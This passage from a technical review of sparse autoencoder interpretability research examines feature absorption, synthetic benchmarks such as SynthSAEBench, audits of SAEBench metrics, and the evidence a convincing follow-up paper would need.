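### Why a task's labels are not the network's features

Except in tiny networks like Bal's, the known answers in these tests describe the task, but the network may divide up the same information differently.

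In Othello, for example, people describe a disc as black or white, but Karvonen and colleagues found that interpretable latents usually track whether a piece belongs to the player about to move. Suppose a latent fires exactly when the square d3 holds one of that player's discs. Scored as a detector of black discs over a whole game, it would be right only about half the time, because the players alternate. Karvonen and colleagues knew about this difference, so they could avoid the problem by using only activations from just before White's moves. A researcher studying a language model might not know about such a difference and might conclude that the latent was bad.

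For the same reason, low coverage is hard to interpret. The SAE may have failed to separate the squares, or the network itself may represent common arrangements of pieces. The linear probe's near-perfect score doesn't show which is true, because a probe can combine many features to work out what is on one square. Simpler labels, such as a word's first letter, have the same problem.

A network may not use the board as a player would. Cao and colleagues cite work by Vafa and colleagues on an Othello model trained on championship games. The model sometimes accepted a move after one opening and rejected it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. Cao and colleagues conclude that a model can predict legal moves and reveal the board almost perfectly while probably relying on memorized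 patterns in move sequences.

Interventions are better evidence than labels alone, because if an edit to GPT-2's activations changes the name it predicts, the edited information must affect the answer. But the supervised dictionary and the best SAEs both passed this test, and Makelov and colleagues designed it so that an SAE could pass with latents different from the supervised dictionary's. The test can therefore show that a dictionary is good enough to control the model on this task, but not which dictionary, if either, contains the features GPT-2 uses.

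## How are synthetic and natural results combined, and do they agree?

Researchers can also run a synthetic test and a language-model test separately and use the result of one to draw conclusions about the other. The strength of the combined evidence depends on which result came first and whether both tests measured the same thing.

### A fault found in Gemma and explained in a toy model

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) first identified feature absorption in a spelling task, described in *A is for Absorption*. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few words with their first letters, then a new word whose first letter it had to supply. They chose spelling because the right answer is always known. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the activations at the new word, then looked for the SAE latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, Google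 DeepMind's public collection.

One latent in layer 3 looked like a decent detector of words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. But it did not fire on "short", although the S probe classified that word correctly. A different latent, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added roughly as much of the "starts with S" direction to the activation as the main latent would have.

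To check whether Gemma used this information, they set the "short" latent to zero and measured how far the score for the correct letter fell relative to the other letters. Zeroing this latent had a far larger effect than zeroing any other. They then removed the S probe's direction from the latent and repeated the test, and the effect disappeared. The "short" latent had absorbed spelling information that a reader would expect to find in the "starts with S" latent.

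This probably happened because "short" always starts with S, so an SAE can use one fewer latent by merging the two features. Nobody can test this in Gemma by making "short" sometimes start with another letter, so Chanin and colleagues built a toy model with four features at right angles in 50 dimensions, all firing at strength 1, and trained an SAE on it with four latents and an L1 penalty. Feature 0 fired in 25% of samples and the others in 5% each. When all four fired independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. They then made feature 1 fire only when feature 0 did, keeping its overall rate at 5% and everything else the same.

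The SAE now learned a latent that fired for feature 0 except when feature 1 was also present. The latent for feature 1 pointed along the sum of the two features' directions. The other two features were unaffected.

Both dictionaries reconstruct every sample exactly, so only the penalty differs. The merged direction has length 1, so it must fire at strength $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ to reproduce both features.

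| Sample | Share of samples | Penalty, correct latents | Penalty, absorbed latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 0 alone | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| Features 0 and 1 | 5% | 2 | 1.41 |
| Neither | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.30 | 0.27 |

If feature 1 sometimes fired without feature 0, the merged latent could not reproduce it, because cancelling the feature 0 part would take a negative amount of it. Independent features sometimes fire alone, so they were not merged.

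Chanin and colleagues measured how common the fault is in SAEs trained on language models. They looked for words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the main latents for that letter. A word counted as absorbed if one other latent clearly had the largest effect on the spelling and was at least slightly aligned with the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of such words divided by the number the probe classified correctly. Every SAE they tested showed some absorption, including those they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Wider and sparser SAEs showed more.

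The synthetic and natural results complement each other well because the toy model shows that a hierarchy is enough to cause absorption, and the experiments on Gemma show the same pattern in a real model, where it affects the output. The exact absorption rates are less reliable. Chanin and colleagues chose the cut-offs by hand, and their method misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature. It also stops working after layer 17, because the spelling information has by then moved to a later token.

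Absorption has also been easier to explain than to fix. In *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* (2025), Chanin trained Matching Pursuit SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with about 32,000 latents, at L0s of about 85 and 265. They showed much more absorption than ordinary SAEs, although Costa and colleagues had designed the architecture partly to handle hierarchies, which seemed likely to help.

### A theory tested on synthetic data and then on trained models

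Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) begin *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* with a theory in which the activation is $x_p = W_p x$, where the columns of $W_p$ are feature directions and $x$ holds the true feature strengths. They assume that the features fire independently and that the SAE has no bias and uses the same weights in its encoder and decoder. They argue that even an SAE with the true directions can get the strengths wrong.

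Their example has three features in two dimensions, with the second and third pointing in opposite directions. If the true strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is (0.5, 0.2), because the last two features nearly cancel. The SAE assigns strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. These reconstruct the activation exactly, so the reconstruction loss is zero, although two of the three strengths are wrong by 0.8.

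If $e$ is the error in the strengths, the SAE's loss measures $\|W_p e\|^2$ when a researcher would want $\|e\|^2$. The difference between them is

$$e^\top (W_p^\top W_p - I)\, e,$$

which is zero if the features don't overlap, or if the SAE makes no errors. Cui and colleagues prove that the errors vanish when features are so sparse that almost never more than one fires at a time, provided that no two directions have a positive overlap.

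For less sparse features they propose a reweighted SAE, which gives each dimension of the activation its own weight in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|\Gamma\,(x_p - \hat{x}_p)\|^2, \qquad \Gamma = \mathrm{diag}(\gamma_1, \gamma_2, \dots), \qquad \gamma_i = s_i^{\alpha}$$

Here $s_i$ is the variance of dimension $i$, which they use as a rough sign that few features share that dimension, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the weights differ. Reweighting can help only when wrong feature strengths cause some reconstruction error. In the example above that error is zero, so no choice of weights can fix it. The activation is also identical to one in which the second feature fires at 0.2 and the third doesn't fire, so the two cases can't be distinguished from the activation alone.

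The first test used synthetic data with 200 features in 20 dimensions and an SAE with 200 latents. As the features became sparser, each latent responded to fewer of them, as the theory predicts. When the features were less sparse, the reweighted SAE recovered their true strengths more accurately than a plain SAE did, with about the same reconstruction error.

Then they trained TopK SAEs on all 12 layers of Pythia-160M, using 32 active latents. The true strengths are unknown in Pythia, so they evaluated the SAEs with automated interpretation. With $\alpha = 1$, the average score rose from 76.1% to 79.8%, and every layer improved, by 0.8 to 6.9 points. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the average gain was only 1.4 points, and two layers got slightly worse. They also report gains on Llama-3-8B and on a small image model.

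An improvement in all 12 layers is unlikely to be luck, so reweighting probably makes latents easier to describe. The improvement is weaker evidence for the theory, because the synthetic test measured errors in the strengths, while automated interpretation concerns only when a latent fires. The theory also predicts a benefit only if the features are not sparse enough, and nobody knows whether that is true of Pythia.

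The two tests may not have used the same method. For Pythia, the paper describes $s_i$ as the variance of the SAE's latents, but the loss needs one weight per activation dimension, and there are 32 times as many latents as dimensions. In the main test on the image model, the same quality measure was used to set the weights and to score the result. Shuffling the weights among the dimensions would be a useful control. If the gain survived, it would have little to do with how many features share each dimension.

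### A synthetic benchmark that reproduces known results

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso worked in the other direction, using five known results from language models to defend SynthSAEBench. The table lists the evidence for each result next to what they found when they trained five designs at L0 values from 15 to 45.

| Pattern | Evidence from language models | Result on SynthSAEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAEs have good latents but poor reconstruction | Best on five of SAEBench's eight metrics | Best F1, about 0.88, and best MCC, about 0.78 |
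| Matching Pursuit SAEs are the reverse | Best reconstruction on Gemma, worst probing | Best explained variance, poor F1 and MCC |
| SAEs detect concepts less well than supervised classifiers | No consistent advantage over simple baselines on 113 tasks | Best SAE 0.88, classifiers 0.974 |
| A higher L0 raises recall and lowers precision | First-letter latents in Gemma Scope | Same trade-off |
| BatchTopK and JumpReLU are about equal | Researchers regard both as state of the art | Nearly identical F1 at an L0 of 20 and 25 |

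The gap between 0.88 and 0.974 overstates how much worse the SAE's latents are. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned a separate threshold for each classifier to maximize its F1, but counted a latent as firing whenever its strength was above zero. Some latents might score much better if their thresholds were tuned too.

The first pattern is the most informative, because it would be easy to expect that better reconstruction means better latents. But it did not appear in the run by Korznikov and colleagues, who had ranked Matryoshka SAEs last. At an L0 of 20, their ranking by explained variance was exactly their ranking by feature recovery:

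| Design | Explained variance | Mean nearest-latent similarity |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 |

The two teams trained and scored their sparse autoencoders differently, which may explain the conflict. But a pattern that depends on such choices is weak evidence that the benchmark resembles a language model.

Improving a design on SynthSAEBench and then checking whether the improvement carries over to a language model is a stronger test than matching known results. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* comes closest to running this test. Its design reached an F1 of 0.97 on SynthSAEBench, partly because of a new encoder that estimates which latents are active and then refines that estimate using the remaining reconstruction error.

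So far that gain has not carried over to language models. The encoder seemed to break when each refinement was as large as on the synthetic data, and the effect of smaller refinements was hard to tell from noise. Some changes raised TPP and lowered SCR. The researcher said the results were not decisive either way, and estimated that testing a single change properly could easily cost more than $1,000 in computing. Another researcher used AI agents to reach an F1 of 0.989 with a different method, which drops latents that contribute little to the reconstruction, but had not tried it on a language model.

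These scores are above or close to those of the supervised classifiers. If the new designs still perform clearly worse than such classifiers on language models, the third pattern in the table will no longer hold for the best SAEs on the benchmark.

### Known features as a check on language-model metrics

Synthetic data can also test the metrics themselves. On SynthSAEBench a researcher can measure how good an SAE really is, run a language-model metric on it, and see whether the two agree.

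Chanin did this in the SAEBench audit with 35 trained SAEs, covering five designs at seven L0 values each. The audit also included the artificial SAE with exactly the first 4,096 true directions, this time with exact firings too. This "oracle" has an MCC and an F1 of 1, so a sound metric should rank it at or near the top.

The metrics needed synthetic versions of their tasks. For probing, Chanin made 92 tasks of the form "is feature 1,347 active?". Some combined two or three features, because a human concept such as "the letter L" might have separate features for uppercase and lowercase. TPP used 60 groups of four sibling features in place of related professions. SCR used 9 to 12 pairs of features from different trees, with one feature as the target and the other as the misleading cue. Chanin left out automated interpretation and RAVEL because they need real text or a real language model.

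The table gives each metric's rank correlation with MCC across the 35 trained SAEs. A correlation of 1 means that the metric and MCC rank the SAEs in the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. The columns show how many latents the test uses: 1, 4 or 16 for probing, and 10, 100 or 500 for TPP and SCR.

| Metric | Fewest | Middle | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, single common features | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
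| Probing, combinations of common and rarer features | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| TPP, common features | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, rarer features | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR, common features | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

"Common" here means the first 4,096 features, which the SAEs have room to learn. Probing scores tracked MCC reasonably well. With 16 latents, however, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on single features, while their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Probing can therefore rank SAEs, but it doesn't show how far they are from perfect.

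TPP at its standard setting of ten latents had no relation to MCC. It did better on rarer features, which the SAEs should not have learned. Chanin suspects TPP picks up some mixing of features rather than the quality of the latents.

SCR looks good when ten latents are removed, with a correlation of 0.65, but the correlation turned negative when more were removed. Even with ten removed, the oracle scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, although every SCR task used features that the oracle represents perfectly. One possible reason is that the oracle has a single latent for each feature, so removing ten also removes latents for other features. An SAE that spreads the misleading cue over ten latents would lose less.

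### How much does SCR depend on the generator?

Chanin repeated the check on three variants of the benchmark and found that SCR's correlation with MCC ran from 0.90 down to −0.10. The audit treats this swing as a further reason to reject SCR, but the figures for probing swing just as far:

| Version of the data | Trained SAEs | Probing, 16 latents | SCR, 10 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 35 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
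| Strengths vary 2.5 times as much | 5 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Features fire half as often | 5 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Features fire 1.5 times as often | 5 | 1.00 | −0.10 |

Chanin attributes probing's 0.00 to an unusual relation between MCC and L0 in that variant, and says SCR's swing is too large to be explained by noise in the sampled tasks. But a rank correlation over only five SAEs is very unstable. Moving the best SAE to last place in an otherwise correct ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0. Each variant also used only one random draw of the tasks, and the audit lists the resulting noise as a limitation that contributes to the differences.

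With the oracle and three deliberately damaged SAEs included, SCR's correlation on the variants ranges from 0.13 to 0.64, which is less dramatic. With the same SAEs included, TPP's correlation for common features is 0.65 to 0.77 on the variants, compared with 0.18 on the standard data. These comparisons are easier because four of the nine SAEs in each variant are either perfect or broken. Still, the variants are a poor basis for telling good metrics from bad ones. The oracle's low rank and the negative correlations in the larger test are much better evidence against SCR.

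### Do the benchmarks vouch for each other?

This evidence is circular. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso justify SynthSAEBench partly by its agreement with SAEBench about Matryoshka SAEs. Chanin then uses SynthSAEBench to argue that two SAEBench metrics are unreliable. Two of the Matryoshka SAEs' five wins came from those metrics, so if Chanin is right, those two wins don't support SynthSAEBench.

The damage is limited because the Matryoshka SAE still wins on absorption, sparse probing and RAVEL. The absorption win is partly built in, since researchers designed both the benchmark's trees and the Matryoshka SAE with absorption in mind, so sparse probing and RAVEL are more independent evidence.

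One researcher, Chanin, also contributed to most of these works. Chanin is an author of the absorption paper, SynthSAEBench, the audit and the post on Matching Pursuit SAEs, and Karvonen and colleagues credit Chanin and a colleague with writing SAEBench's absorption metric. Such overlap is common in a small field, and to Chanin's credit, the audit criticizes a suite Chanin helped to build. But if a shared assumption is wrong, such as that features are fixed directions in neat trees, agreement between these works won't reveal it.

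Several findings don't depend on the circle:

- The audit measured noise in SCR and TPP, and their falling scores during training, on Gemma. Those results would stand if SynthSAEBench did not exist.
- The link between hierarchy and absorption rests on a toy model, a proof and the spelling experiments, all of which came before both benchmarks.
- Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well and probe badly on both Gemma and SynthSAEBench. Chanin never ran SCR or TPP on the Gemma versions because they were too slow, so discarding those metrics changes nothing.
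- The evidence in *Sparse but Wrong* that a very low L0 is harmful comes from a small toy model and from probing on Gemma and Llama.

The finding that SCR does not give the oracle a high score depends only a little on how closely SynthSAEBench's data resemble a language model. It is enough that the features are real, the task is fair and the oracle represents the features perfectly. A metric of SAE quality should give a perfect SAE a high score in such simple conditions.

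The favorable assessment of probing depends much more on the benchmark. Concluding that probing tracks the true features of Gemma requires assuming that a correlation found on synthetic data also holds for Gemma, and the repeatable probing scores on Gemma don't show whether it does. The ranking of Matryoshka SAEs above the other designs is the least secure result because it depends on the circular argument and conflicts with the independent run.

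### What a convincing paper would show

Suppose a team designs an SAE to prevent absorption. Before training, the team groups latents into families, each with a parent and several children, and applies the sparsity penalty only to the strongest active latent in each family. Firing "starts with S" alongside "short" would then not increase the penalty.

The four-feature toy model is a good place for the team to begin. When features 0 and 1 both fire, the penalty is now 1 for the correct latents and 1.41 for the absorbed ones. The average penalty is 0.25 for the correct dictionary and 0.27 for the absorbed one, so it favors the correct dictionary of the two. But training can also find dictionaries that the team did not consider. In the plane of the two features, latents pointing along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) also reconstruct everything perfectly. When feature 0 fires alone, both latents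 fire at 0.71, and the penalty for their family is only 0.71. When both features fire, the first latent fires at 1.41. The average penalty for these latents is 0.21, lower than the 0.25 for the correct ones.

A toy run would expose this loophole in minutes, whereas on Gemma the team might see only that absorption had fallen. If they close the loophole with a revised penalty, they should repeat the toy run with independent features to check whether the families create a new fault when there is no absorption to fix.

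The team should next run SynthSAEBench, with several training runs at each L0 and equal tuning for the competing designs. They should tune on some versions of the data and report results on others. Recall matters more than MCC here because an absorbed parent latent can keep exactly the right direction but fail to fire. They should also test on data without trees, because if the new design wins by just as much there, its advantage has nothing to do with absorption.

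Before training on a language model, the team should write down what they expect. For example, they might predict that the "starts with S" latent will now fire on "short", and that removing the "short" latent will no longer damage Gemma's spelling. A chess model is a useful intermediate test because "there is a white knight on f3" always implies "there is a white piece on f3", and the rules supply both labels.

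On language models, the team needs at least two model families and three training runs per design. This is feasible at a modest scale, since Chanin trained 12 SAEs on 300 million tokens each in about 36 hours on one H100. The team should compare designs at the same L0, include the baselines with frozen random parts, and report probing and RAVEL results as well as absorption. They should also measure absorption on something other than spelling, such as animals and dog breeds, in case the fix works only for first letters.

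The last test compares the SAE with a well-tuned logistic regression on a task where missed cases matter a lot, such as finding every example of a rare kind of harmful text. If absorption falls but the SAE detects no more of those examples, absorption was not limiting its performance on that task. The results would still support the claim that the fault was fixed, but not that SAEs became more useful.
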